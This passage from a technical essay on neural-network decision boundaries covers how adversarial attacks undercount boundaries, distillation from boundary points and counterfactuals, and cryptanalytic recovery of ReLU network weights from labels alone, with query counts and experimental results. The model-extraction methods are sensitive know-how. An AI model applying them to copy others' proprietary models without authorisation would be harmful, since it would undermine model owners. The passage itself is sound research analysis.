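If the attack changes the label, the boundary must be within ε of the point, but it may still be that close if the attack fails. For example, the point (1.005, 0.004) is outside the diamond and 0.009 from the boundary point (0.996, 0.004). With ε = 0.01, the attack lowers both coordinates and ends at (0.995, −0.006), where F is 0.001, so the label hasn't changed. Lowering only the first coordinate would have changed it, but the attack also lowers the second and crosses a fold. Because attacks can miss a nearby boundary in this way, the estimated volume is a lower bound, apart from sampling error.

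Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) measured how often such failures happen in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*. They compared the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step, with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many smaller steps within the same budget. They also improved PGD, for example by aiming for the second most likely class when the loss was too close to zero to give a useful gradient. The table shows their results for one CIFAR-10 architecture with a budget of 4/255. The last column is the number of images whose label the fast gradient sign method changed, divided by the number for improved PGD.

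| Training method | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under one-step attack | Accuracy under improved PGD | Share found by one-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.65% | 21.90% | 0% | 76% |
| Penalty on large weights | 93.64% | 31.47% | 0.02% | 66% |
| Penalty that grows during training | 91.52% | 47.83% | 0.63% | 48% |
| Limit on each layer's largest stretch | 87.34% | 31.50% | 2.25% | 66% |
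| Adversarial training | 82.67% | 67.62% | 64.82% | 84% |

In these tests, the attack found 48 to 84 per cent of the nearby boundary, depending on the training method. Comparisons between networks would still be valid if this share were constant. Because it varies, and dropout also changes the training method, some of the differences in boundary volume could come from the attack working better on some networks than on others.

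Vanishing gradients are one cause of failed attacks. When a network assigns its label a probability close to 1, the gradient of the loss is close to zero. The attack uses only the gradient's signs, so a tiny gradient still produces a full step, but a gradient that the computer rounds to zero produces none. Multiplying the diamond's F by 100,000 doesn't move the boundary, but at (0.52, 0.47) F becomes −1,000, the other class's probability rounds to zero, and the attack stops working. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks, this scaling would eliminate about 95 per cent of the diamond's hits.

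*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a real network with this problem. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective, but dividing the logits by a constant made the attack much more successful.

Networks are especially likely to be overconfident far from the data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes a typical ReLU network arbitrarily confident in the label it assigns. The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixels stay between 0 and 1.

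The attack should fail less often in Burfitt and colleagues' measurements than in Lee and Chandrakasan's. Burfitt and colleagues used an ε 5 to 50 times smaller, and F bends less over a shorter step. Vanishing gradients should also cause few failures. A vanishing gradient doesn't affect the count at a point far from the boundary, because that point should be a miss anyway. It lowers the count only if the network is almost certain of its label within ε of the boundary, which requires F to be extremely steep. But Burfitt and colleagues used only the one-step attack, so the size of the undercount is unknown. Running a stronger attack on a few thousand of the missed points would give a better estimate.

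### Cause or correlation

The experiments show at most a correlation between boundary volume and accuracy. Burfitt and colleagues changed the dropout rate, and both volume and accuracy changed with it. Dropout could have improved accuracy in some other way and altered the boundary as a side effect.

All the convolutional networks also trained for longer at higher dropout rates. The MNIST networks trained with SGD, for example, made 200 passes through the data without dropout and 450 with a dropout rate of 0.5. Mickisch and colleagues found that the boundary moves closer to images as training continues, so the effects of dropout and training time are difficult to separate.

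A better test of causation would be to reduce the volume directly and see whether accuracy improves. Adversarial training comes close to this. *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2021) shows that the error rate under attack is the ordinary error rate plus a term for the boundary's size. This term is the share of the data that the network classifies correctly but that lies within ε of a wrong label, so it measures one side of a tube around the boundary, weighted by how common the inputs are. In *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, Bungert and Stinson (2022) proved that as ε shrinks, a suitably scaled version of this term approaches a perimeter weighted by the densities of the two classes. Adversarial training therefore penalises large amounts of boundary where data are common.

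Adversarial training can raise or lower accuracy, so having less boundary near the data does not reliably make a network more accurate. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, adversarial training reduced a large network's error rate on ordinary digits from 1.14 to 0.78 per cent. In Lee and Chandrakasan's experiments on CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 91.65 to 82.67 per cent.

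A more robust network can have a more complex boundary. In *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022) proved that resisting input changes above a certain size requires a more complex boundary than classifying the unaltered data correctly. They also found that leading robust image classifiers have more complex boundaries than ordinary ones.

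## Copying a classifier from its boundary points

If boundary points contain the important information about a classifier, a second network trained on them should classify inputs the same way as the first. *Knowledge Distillation with Adversarial Samples Supporting Decision Boundary* (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2018) tested a version of this idea in knowledge distillation, where a small network (the student) learns to imitate a larger trained one (the teacher). In ordinary distillation, the student learns from the correct labels and from the probabilities the teacher assigns to the training images. Heo and colleagues added training points near the teacher's decision boundary.

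### Adding boundary points to distillation

Their search starts from a training image and picks another class. F is the teacher's score for the image's own class minus its score for the other class. Each step changes the image x to

x − η·(F(x) + ε)·u

where u is the gradient of F scaled to length 1, η is 0.3 and ε is a small positive number. The steps get shorter as the gap closes, and ε makes sure that the search crosses the boundary instead of only creeping up to it. The search stops as soon as F is negative. It fails if a third class takes the lead or if ten steps aren't enough. The result is an adversarial example just past the boundary, since no bisection follows to turn it into a borderline point.

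The student then minimises

(loss on the labels) + α·(mismatch with the teacher on training images) + β·(mismatch with the teacher on boundary points).

Both mismatches compare the two networks' probabilities, with the logits divided by 3 to make the probabilities less extreme. β starts at 2 and falls to 0 three quarters of the way through training, because students did worse when training used the boundary points until the end.

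The table shows the accuracy of three students on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten runs. The teacher, a 26-layer ResNet, reached 92.55 per cent.

| Student | No teacher | Ordinary distillation | With boundary points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 8 layers | 86.02% | 86.66% | 87.32% |
| ResNet, 14 layers | 89.11% | 89.75% | 90.34% |
| ResNet, 20 layers | 90.16% | 90.77% | 91.23% |

Boundary points roughly doubled the benefit of distillation, but that benefit was small to begin with. The gain was larger when Heo and colleagues reduced the training set. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, boundary points raised accuracy from 52.35 to 52.99 per cent. Two methods that copy the teacher's internal layers raised it more.

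Heo and colleagues also replaced their boundary points with other altered images. For the smallest student, random noise gave an accuracy of 86.73 per cent, DeepFool 86.95 and the fast gradient sign method 87.06. Noise barely improved accuracy, so the benefit doesn't come merely from having more inputs. Closeness to the boundary can't be the whole explanation either, because DeepFool stops just past the boundary but did slightly worse than the fast gradient sign method, which can overshoot it. The choice of the other class also mattered, since the search favours classes that the teacher considers likely, and picking the class at random lowered accuracy from 87.32 to 87.08 per cent.

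To check whether the boundary itself had moved, they compared the changes that take a test image across the teacher's boundary with those that take it across the student's. Ordinary distillation mainly made the lengths of these changes more similar, while using boundary points also made their directions more similar. The average cosine between the directions was still no higher than about 0.25, an angle of roughly 75 degrees, so the student's boundary was far from a copy. Even so, two random directions in 3,072 dimensions would have a cosine near 0.

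These students also trained on the whole training set. They could not have learned the task from borderline points alone, because a two-class student that outputs 0.5 everywhere matches the teacher at every borderline point. Reversing the sign of F also swaps all the labels without moving the boundary. A student therefore also needs some points on each side of the boundary.

### How many points a copy needs

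A bank that rejects a loan application might tell the applicant which changes would get it accepted. The nearest input that gets a different answer is called a counterfactual, and it lies right at the boundary. In *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, Dissanayake and Dutta (2024) worked out how many counterfactuals someone needs to copy a classifier like the bank's.

Suppose the accepted region is convex, so that a straight line between any two accepted inputs stays inside it. The segment from a rejected input to its counterfactual is the shortest path to the boundary, so it gives both a boundary point and the normal there, which define a tangent hyperplane. Because the accepted region is convex, it lies entirely on one side of each tangent, and n tangents bound a shape that contains it. The copy accepts everything inside this shape, so it wrongly accepts inputs that are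 inside the shape but outside the true region.

For a circle, four evenly spaced tangents make a square whose area is 27 per cent larger than the circle's. Eight tangents reduce the excess to 5.5 per cent and sixteen to 1.3 per cent. In d dimensions, Dissanayake and Dutta prove that the expected error on uniformly random inputs shrinks in proportion to

n^(−2/(d−1))

as n grows. They take the rate from a theorem by Böröczky and Reitzner on shapes enclosed by random tangents. One can see where the exponent comes from by noting that the boundary has d − 1 dimensions, so n points on it are about n^(−1/(d−1)) apart. The gap between a tangent and a curved surface grows with the square of the distance from the point where they touch, which doubles the exponent.

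Halving the error therefore takes 2^((d−1)/2) times as many points. This factor is 2 for d = 3, about 23 for d = 10, and about 10^118 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit.

The theorem describes a limit, and the error fell faster than this in Dissanayake and Dutta's tests with spherical boundaries. The theorem also requires a smooth, convex boundary. Dissanayake and Dutta point out that few networks guarantee convexity, and Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary curved both towards and away from the image at every point they measured.

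ReLU networks need a different argument because their boundaries consist of flat pieces. One tangent copies a whole piece exactly, so four counterfactuals are enough for the diamond if each lies on a different side and none is a corner. Dissanayake and Dutta divide the input space into small cells and assume that the boundary is flat within each cell. Let k be the number of cells the boundary crosses, and suppose that for each of these cells, at least a share v of all inputs have their counterfactual there. Then n random queries recover the entire boundary with a probability of at least

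1 − k·(1 − v)^n.

With k = 4 and v = 0.1, 50 queries give at least a 97.9 per cent chance of a complete copy. The 784-input diamond, however, has 2^784 pieces that are all alike and share the inputs equally, so v is at most 2^−784 and a complete copy is again infeasible.

### Copying with a few hundred queries

In practice, one trains a network on the queries and their counterfactuals instead of assembling tangents. Treating the counterfactuals as ordinary accepted inputs puts the copy's boundary in the wrong place. Suppose a classifier with one input accepts everything from 0.5 upwards, and the highest rejected query is 0.3. Every counterfactual is then at 0.5, and a network that sets its threshold midway between the rejected and accepted inputs puts it at 0.4. Dissanayake and Dutta's loss penalises the copy for a counterfactual only when the copy gives it a probability below 0.5. Once every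 counterfactual reaches that probability, they no longer lower the threshold, and the rejected inputs can raise it towards 0.5.

They tested this on four datasets about loans, income and criminal reoffending, with 10 to 24 features each. After 400 queries, copies trained with the new loss agreed with the original networks on 94 to 99 per cent of test cases, compared with 89 to 92 per cent for copies trained with the counterfactuals as ordinary examples. On uniformly random inputs, agreement with the new loss was 91 to 96 per cent.

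The loss works only if the counterfactuals are close to the boundary. Programs designed to produce realistic counterfactuals often return points well inside the accepted region. With one such program and 200 queries, the new loss raised agreement on test cases from 78 to 82 per cent but lowered it on random inputs from 85 to 78 per cent. *RECAST* (2026) is a newer method for building copies from counterfactuals when data and access to the original are limited.

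### Why copies of image classifiers can agree on real images

The factor of 10^118 applies to errors on uniformly random inputs, which for images are static. Agreement on static is a poor measure of how good a copy is. When Somepalli and colleagues plotted the labels that networks give to images of random pixels, one network classified all of them as birds. A copy that labeled every input "bird" would agree with that network on nearly all random inputs, but on only about a tenth of real CIFAR-10 images.

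The convex case shows the same problem. A ball of radius 0.5 touches every side of the 784-dimensional unit cube but fills only about 10^−889 of it. If the accepted region were this ball, a copy that rejected everything would use no boundary points and still be wrong on only that share of random inputs. The theorem describes how quickly the error shrinks, but not whether the remaining errors matter.

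Agreement on real images is easier. Two classifiers disagree about an image only if it lies between their boundaries, and training on the same task pushes both boundaries into the gaps between the same groups of images. If each classifier labels 95 per cent of test images correctly, they must agree on at least 90 per cent, however much their boundaries differ elsewhere. Real images may also lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. If the convex rate held within a 20-dimensional surface, halving the error would take about 700 times as many points, which is a large increase but not an absurd one. Dissanayake and Dutta's theorem doesn't cover this case.

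### How far two separately trained networks agree

Networks trained separately for the same task agree on many inputs, so a copy's agreement with the original should be compared with theirs. Somepalli and colleagues measured this baseline by training networks of the same design several times on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. They compared two networks' labels at 2,500 points on each of 500 planes, each passing through three training images. The last column of the table, calculated from the accuracy, gives the lowest possible agreement between two networks that are each right that often.

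| Network | Test accuracy | Agreement on the planes | Minimum agreement on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.30% | 83.74% | 90.60% |
| VGG | 93.13% | 80.92% | 86.26% |
| MLP-Mixer | 82.04% | 66.51% | 64.08% |
| Vision transformer | 75.49% | 75.13% | 50.98% |

Two ResNets or two VGG networks therefore agree less often between images than on the test images. Even so, two independently trained ResNets agree on more than four fifths of the planes, so a copy that matched its original to that extent would be no better than a network trained from scratch. For ResNet-18, this baseline ranged from 79.81 to 87.22 per cent depending on the optimiser. Agreement also fell sharply at the intermediate network widths where the boundary fragments.

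Networks of different designs agreed less. Somepalli and colleagues say that ResNet-18 and the vision transformer make similar predictions on test data but draw dramatically different boundaries. Their accuracy figures don't fit the claim of similar predictions. One network classifies 95.30 per cent of the images correctly and the other 75.49 per cent, so they must disagree on at least 19.8 per cent.

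*Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues, 2023) calls disagreement between training runs on the same test point "churn" and proposes comparing the distributions of the two networks' score gaps. This could reveal differences in confidence that the labels don't show. But matching distributions wouldn't show that the boundaries match. If one network had gaps of 2 and −2 on two images and the other had −2 and 2, their distributions would be identical even though they disagreed about both images.

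Somepalli and colleagues also tested ordinary distillation. Almost every student matched its teacher more closely on the planes than a network with the same design and starting weights trained without a teacher. Ordinary distillation therefore transfers some information about the boundary even without boundary points. Measuring what boundary points add requires comparing them with ordinary distillation, as Heo and colleagues did.

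### Counterfactual sentences for language models

Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations*, applied the idea to language models that classify texts. For a sentence such as "I loved the movie", a counterfactual might be "I hated the movie". GPT-4o writes the counterfactuals by changing each text as little as possible, and the teacher classifies each one to check that the label has changed. The student learns from the teacher's probabilities on both texts.

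To keep the comparison fair, Hamman and colleagues fixed the total number of training texts. Ordinary distillation used k real texts, while their method used k/2 real texts and k/2 rewrites. The teacher, trained on the full dataset, had 100 million parameters, and the student had 44 million. The table shows the student's accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Task | 8 real texts | 4 real texts and 4 rewrites | 512 real texts | 256 real texts and 256 rewrites |
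|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 67.1% | 75.8% | 84.6% | 86.0% |
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | 69.3% | 73.9% | 77.1% | 79.1% |
| IMDB film reviews | 71.4% | 83.5% | 91.7% | 91.3% |
| Short film reviews (SST2) | 61.7% | 71.9% | 89.9% | 89.2% |
| Yelp reviews | 71.4% | 74.0% | 91.6% | 91.3% |
| Tweets (Sentiment140) | 58.0% | 62.9% | 80.2% | 78.4% |

Another form of distillation also matches the teacher's internal layers. With this method, a student trained on eight texts scored 76.0 per cent on IMDB without rewrites and 86.1 per cent with them. The advantage mostly disappeared by 512 texts, although rewrites could still replace half of the real texts with little loss in performance.

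These gains are much larger than Heo and colleagues', but it is less clear that they come from the boundary. A teacher would probably be very confident that "I hated the movie" is negative, so a rewrite that changes only one word can still be far from the boundary. GPT-4o's grasp of sentiment and grammar also helps the student by producing well-chosen examples. The teacher's probabilities did contribute, since the rewrites helped considerably less when Hamman and colleagues kept only its labels.

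They offer two theorems in support. In one, for logistic regression, a training point contributes information about the weights in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the teacher's probability for one class. This is 0.25 on the boundary and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so a boundary point contributes about 25 times as much. However, the theorem assumes the student is trained only on labels drawn at random with these probabilities. A distilled student is trained on the probabilities themselves, and for a linear model, a few exact values from anywhere in the input space could be enough to solve for the weights.

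The other theorem covers nonlinear networks. Suppose each text and its counterfactual are at most α apart and the student matches the teacher exactly on both. Both boundaries then cross the segment between the text and its counterfactual, so the crossings are at most α apart. If every point on either boundary is within ε of one of these crossings, no point on one boundary is more than α + ε from the other boundary.

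Most of the difficulty is in making ε small. Halving it multiplies the number of points needed to cover a (d − 1)-dimensional boundary by about 2^(d−1), or 10^236 for an MNIST digit. This is even worse than the rate for tangents, because the theorem doesn't use the normals. The theorem also assumes that the student has no stray pieces of boundary far from the training pairs, but a copy might have them.

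In *CoffeQA*, Kehelella and Dutta (2026) extended the method to models that answer questions about a passage. Each counterfactual is the original passage edited to contain a different answer, such as another date or place. They keep a counterfactual only if the teacher gives the new answer and relies on the passage to do so.

Kehelella and Dutta also found that real examples near the teacher's boundary, used alone, made distillation from a few examples worse. Pairing them with counterfactuals helped. For a T5 student with 220 million parameters, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, rose from 66.42 to 69.27. Overlap with the teacher's own answers rose from 68.51 to 71.50, so the student became a closer copy. But the baseline used only the examples nearest the boundary, which they had just shown to be a poor choice. A comparison with randomly chosen examples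 would better show how much the counterfactuals add.

### Checking a smaller network near the boundary

In distillation, most researchers measure the student's accuracy, which can stay the same even if the boundary moves. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, looked at inputs near the boundary. They split a trained classifier into one smaller network per class by removing half the units in each, without changing the remaining weights. Their program learns which units to keep from ordinary data and from boundary points, which it finds with an attack followed by bisection. The combined classifier returns the class whose network gives the highest score.

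Lee and colleagues then compared the copy's labels with the original's on the fifth of the test inputs where the original's two highest scores were closest. They had set a limit of 10 per cent disagreement. For BERT, a language model, the labels differed on 5.2 per cent of these inputs when it sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 categories (DBPedia), and on 21.3 per cent when it sorted news articles into four (AG News), so only the DBPedia copy passed. Two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 also failed. On DBPedia, the error for single classes ranged from 1.7 to 50.7 per cent.

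This is a stricter test than overall accuracy, but it selects inputs by their score gap, which is only a rough guide to distance from the boundary. The cut-off is also relative, so if a network is confident about nearly every input, even the fifth with the smallest gaps is mostly easy cases. This may partly explain why DBPedia passed and AG News didn't. The 10 per cent limit would be easier to interpret if we knew how often two separately trained BERT classifiers disagree on the same inputs.

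## Recovering a network's weights from its boundary

Distillation gives a student that approximates its teacher's boundary. Cryptographers have tried the harder task of recovering the teacher's weights using only the labels it outputs. If this is possible, the boundary contains almost all the information about the network. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to breaking a cipher. Many ciphers also alternate linear steps with simple nonlinear ones, and the weights correspond to the secret key.

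Earlier attacks of this kind used the network's scores. Along a straight line through input space, a ReLU network's scores change at a constant rate until a unit switches on or off, and then the rate jumps. An attacker who sees the scores can therefore detect every switch that affects them, but one who sees only labels can't, because the label usually stays the same when a unit switches. Bisection finds points where the label changes, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, these are only points where the two highest scores are equal, and usually no unit switches there.

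### Creases in the diamond

The boundary usually folds where it crosses a unit's switching surface, so its folds reveal switches that the labels would otherwise hide.

In the diamond network, F(x) = |x1| + |x2| − 1, the gradient is (1, 1) on the upper right side and (1, −1) on the lower right side. The two sides meet at the corner (1, 0), where the units max(0, x2) and max(0, −x2) switch. The difference between the gradients is

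(1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2),

which is parallel to these units' weight vectors, (0, 1) and (0, −1). All other units contribute the same amount to both gradients, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the effect of the units that switch.

With label-only access, one can measure the direction of the boundary's normal but not the length of the gradient. Subtracting the normals gives the right direction in the diamond because the two gradients are equally long, but it usually doesn't in other networks. For the network max(0, x1) + max(0, x2) − 1, the gradients at (1, 0) are (1, 1) above the crease and (1, 0) below it, and their difference is (0, 1). Scaling the gradients to length 1 gives the normals (0.71, 0.71) and (1, 0), whose difference, (−0.29, 0.71), points in the wrong direction.

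A second crease solves this problem. In the diamond, the same two units also switch at the opposite corner, (−1, 0). The line through both corners, x2 = 0, is the units' switching surface, and its normal is (0, 1). The positions of the corners give the direction of the weights, so gradient lengths aren't needed.

The diamond is unusual because two of its units switch on the same line, so the creases show only their combined effect. Carlini and colleagues assume that no two switching surfaces are parallel, which is true for almost all weights.

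### Dual points

Carlini and colleagues call a point a dual point if it is on both the decision boundary and some unit's switching surface. The diamond's dual points are its four corners. With more inputs, the dual points form flat creases with two dimensions fewer than the input space. In the three-input diamond, an octahedron, these creases are the edges.

The edge from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) lies in the plane x3 = 0, where two units switch. This edge alone doesn't determine the plane, because infinitely many planes contain it. The edge from (0, 1, 0) to (−1, 0, 0) also lies in x3 = 0, and no other plane contains both edges.

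This requires knowing which creases belong to the same unit. Two creases from one first-layer unit always lie in a single hyperplane, while two from different units usually don't. In the octahedron, however, the edges from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) and from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1) belong to different units but both lie in the plane x1 + x2 + x3 = 1, which is a face of the boundary and not a switching surface. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, found the same kind of false match in the deeper layers of trained networks. They reject a candidate unit if its weight vector is parallel to the normal of the boundary next to the crease.

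The 784-input diamond has too many pieces to copy one by one, but only 784 switching surfaces. Two different creases are enough to determine each surface, so 1,568 well-chosen dual points would be enough to find them all.

### Signs and deeper layers

The creases give a unit's weight vector up to a scaling factor, which can be negative. The factor's sign matters because it determines on which side of the switching surface the unit is active.

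The network max(0, x1) + max(0, x2) − 1 shows one way to find which side of a crease a unit is active on. The second unit switches at (1, 0). The boundary's normal is parallel to (1, 1) above the crease and to (1, 0) below it. Where the second unit is off, the normal has to be a multiple of the first unit's weight vector, (1, 0). This is true only below the crease, so the second unit is off below and on above.

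The same reasoning works in the first layer of a network with 784 inputs and 128 units, because the other 127 weight vectors can't combine to produce every direction. In later layers the other vectors often can, so Carlini and colleagues use a statistical test. A unit that is on passes its changes to later layers, whose units then tend to switch sooner. From a unit's crease, the next crease along the boundary caused by a later layer is therefore usually closer on the side where that unit is on. In their tests, later units changed about 1.2 times as fast on that side. Because this difference is small, they took a majority vote over 100 to 1,000 or more dual points per unit.

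Once the first layer is known, one can calculate its output for any input. The switching surface of a second-layer unit bends in input space but is flat in the space of first-layer outputs, so the same geometry applies there, and the process continues layer by layer. However, a dual point gives no information about a weight if the unit feeding that weight is off, because the weight is then multiplied by zero. Deeper layers therefore need more, and more varied, dual points. In Carlini and colleagues' main experiment, a few thousand were enough for the early layers, but later layers could require millions.

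### What the labels cannot determine

Some properties of a network have no effect on its labels, so no number of queries can reveal them:

- **Units that never shape the boundary.** Adding max(0, x1 − 5) to the diamond's F changes the score only where x1 is above 5. F is already positive there, so every label stays the same. A unit that is never on has no effect either.
- **The scale of each unit.** Since max(0, 3z) = 3·max(0, z), one can triple a unit's incoming weights and constant and divide its outgoing weights by 3 without changing the network's function.
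- **The order of units within a layer.** Swapping two units together with their weights changes nothing.
- **The scale of the scores.** Doubling F doesn't move the boundary. With several classes, one can also add the same quantity to every score.

Labels alone therefore don't reveal how confident the network is. Networks with the same boundary can even have scores that differ in shape. A ReLU network with an extra layer can compute F + max(0, F), which doubles the diamond's score gap outside the boundary and leaves it unchanged inside. The extra unit switches on the boundary itself, so it adds no crease to the boundary. Attacks of this kind assume that the attacker knows the number of layers and units, which rules out such additions.

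They also assume that the network is fully connected, calculates with high precision and accepts any numbers as input, including pixel values no photograph could have.

### The first recoveries

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, published the first method for recovering a ReLU network from labels alone. It applies to networks with a single output and recovers F up to a positive constant. They report recovering networks with up to 100,000 parameters within hours on one processor core, but the cost depends mainly on the number of units. With n hidden units in k layers, the amount of computation grows like

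n · 2^(n² + n + k).

According to Carlini and colleagues, the networks recovered this way had at most 4 hidden units. The main obstacle was the signs, since the method tried every combination. For two hidden layers, this takes about 17 million steps with 4 units and 5 × 10^34 with 10.

Carlini and colleagues' method avoids this search. They claim that its queries and running time grow only polynomially with the size of the network. They tested it mainly on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 hidden units in four layers and 935,370 parameters. They recovered the weights, usually to at least 18 bits of precision, or about one part in 260,000. They also recovered all 832 signs correctly, although 13 units needed a second run.

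This experiment tested the steps separately, not as a complete attack using only labels. Carlini and colleagues calculated the boundary's normals from the network's own weights, whereas an outsider would have to find the normals by bisection. They left out the time needed to group the dual points by unit, which they estimated at weeks. For each layer, they also assumed that the earlier layers had been recovered perfectly, so the test doesn't show how errors build up. They left a complete label-only version to future work.

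### Is the cost really polynomial?

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, argue that the claim depends on the unrealistic assumption that a polynomial number of queries is enough to find dual points for every unit. A unit that is almost always on or almost always off has very few. For example, if a unit is off for one random input in a million, the probability that two random inputs put it in different states is only about two in a million. In the tenth layer of trained networks, Ito and colleagues found that a unit's share of the dual points was proportional to this probability.

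They then looked for such units in networks with 20 layers of up to 256 units, trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In each layer, they took the unit least often off and the unit least often on. Both probabilities fell exponentially with depth, so the number of queries needed to observe a switch would rise exponentially.

Leaving out a unit that is almost always off rarely changes anything. A unit that is almost always on, which Ito and colleagues call persistent, affects every unit in the next layer. To measure this effect, they left out one persistent unit in the ninth layer and tried to recover the tenth. Using more dual points reduced the error at first, but then it levelled off. The remaining error was smaller in wider networks, but an attacker can't choose the network's width.

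The evidence for exponential running time is a trend in two kinds of trained networks, which doesn't prove that every method must be this slow. The trend is with the number of layers, so at a fixed depth the running time could still be polynomial in the number of units per layer.

Ito and colleagues also propose a partial solution. Where a unit is on, its ReLU has no effect, so it outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. For example, if all inputs were between 0 and 1, the unit max(0, x1 + x2 + 1) would always output x1 + x2 + 1. A unit in the next layer that multiplies this by 3 receives 3x1 + 3x2 + 3, and its creases reveal the combined weights. The recovered network then gives the same labels as the original as long as the persistent unit stays on.

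Recovering the exact weights still seems to become exponentially harder with depth, but making a copy that matches the network on nearly all random inputs may not. However, random inputs look like static, and a unit that almost never switches between active and inactive on them could switch more often on photographs.

### Faster grouping and complete recoveries

Two papers from August and September 2026 made other parts of the extraction more efficient. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sped up the grouping of dual points. Carlini and colleagues' method compares whole creases in pairs, and each comparison requires a heavy calculation. The new method first estimates a weight vector from each dual point. Two points on the same unit's switching surface give nearly parallel estimates, so the method can group points by quickly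 comparing directions. Grouping 2,000 dual points took about a minute instead of an estimated 847 hours.

With label-only access, the attack recovered the weights of the first two layers of an MNIST network with 64 inputs and four layers of 64 units, apart from the signs. The first layer took about 21 million queries and the second 1.8 billion. The third-layer recovery was stopped after 26 units. The attack also recovered both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier with max-pooling, in 12.7 hours with 2.1 billion queries. Creases from different positions in the image all help determine a convolutional layer's weights, because the layer reuses them across the image.

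They still used the internal gradients to find dual points on a network of the same design as Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier. They recovered the first layer and 238 of the 256 units in the second. They estimated that grouping the first layer's points with the older method would have taken about 826,000 hours, or 94 years. Faster grouping doesn't make rare switches easier to find, so the objection about depth still stands.

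Carlini and colleagues have since updated their paper with a complete label-only recovery. According to Ito and colleagues' 2026 paper, the demonstration used an untrained network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units. Its weight vectors were at right angles to one another, and its constants kept each unit on for about half of all inputs. Both properties make the signs much easier to find.

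Ito and colleagues then recovered trained networks from labels alone. They replaced the walk along the boundary with a test that needs no further queries. On the side where a unit is on, its weight vector is part of the boundary's normal, as in the change from (1, 0) to (1, 1) above, so the angle between the normal and the weight vector varies more from one dual point to the next than on the other side. In a network with five layers of 128 units, this test found 506 of 510 signs in layers two to five, using 50 dual points per unit. The older test found 337 with the same points, though it was designed for more points.

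The complete recoveries used smaller networks, with 784 inputs and 16 units in each hidden layer.

| Training data | Hidden layers | Hidden units recovered | Queries | Same label on random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 64 of 64 | 5.3 billion | 98.477% |
| MNIST | 6 | 93 of 96 | 106 billion | 99.948% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 64 of 64 | 5.3 billion | 100.000% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 95 of 96 | 106 billion | 99.744% |

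The missing units were never on, or were on for at most 1 per cent of random inputs. Once scaled to length 1, every recovered weight vector in the hidden layers was within 0.00001 of the true one. This is stronger evidence than agreement between labels, which Ito and colleagues measured on static.

They suggest that numerical errors and missing units could explain the remaining disagreements. Missing units can't explain the lowest figure, 98.477 per cent, because that recovery found all 64 hidden units. The reported weight error doesn't cover the units' constants or the output layer, so a larger error in either could be the cause.

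Collecting dual points used nearly all the queries, about 265,000 per point. Finding a normal takes many queries because each of the 784 pixels needs a separate search. The researchers collected 20,000 dual points for the networks with four hidden layers and 400,000 for those with six. Two depths are too few to tell whether this twentyfold increase reflects exponential or polynomial growth. None of these networks had a persistent unit, so the experiment doesn't test the 2025 objection.

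### An exact description without an explanation

A complete set of weights gives the network's own equation for the boundary. A reader can see the diamond's shape from its four weight vectors. The CIFAR-10 classifier's equation contains 935,370 numbers, and a reader can't tell from them which features separate two classes.

A network's developers already have its weights. Most of the researchers who cut slices through boundaries, measured their curvature or generated borderline images also had the weights, and they still needed those methods. An outsider who recovers the weights would need them too.

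The recovered networks are also far smaller than those in common use. The largest trained network recovered completely from labels has about 14,000 parameters, roughly one ten-thousandth of the number in VGG16. Carlini and colleagues' network is larger but classifies only 52 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 99.5 per cent for the best network they cite.

Besides being limited by network size, the method relies on flat pieces and sharp creases, so it doesn't carry over directly to networks with smooth units or attention layers. The current attack would also fail against a service that accepts only ordinary image files, because rounding the pixel values makes it impossible to locate a crease precisely.

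## Mapping a language model's boundary on a grid

If a task has only two numeric inputs, one can map a language model's decision boundary by asking the model to label every point on a grid. This requires neither the model's weights nor an adversarial search. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) did this in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models* for models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters from the Llama and Mistral families, and for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

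### A classifier made from a prompt

The models relied on in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. The prompt listed pairs of numbers with their labels, such as 64 and 24 with the label "Bar" and 96 and 49 with the label "Foo". It ended with a new pair and asked for its label. With x as the new pair, the score gap is

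F(x) = (logit of "Foo" as the next token) − (logit of "Bar" as the next token),

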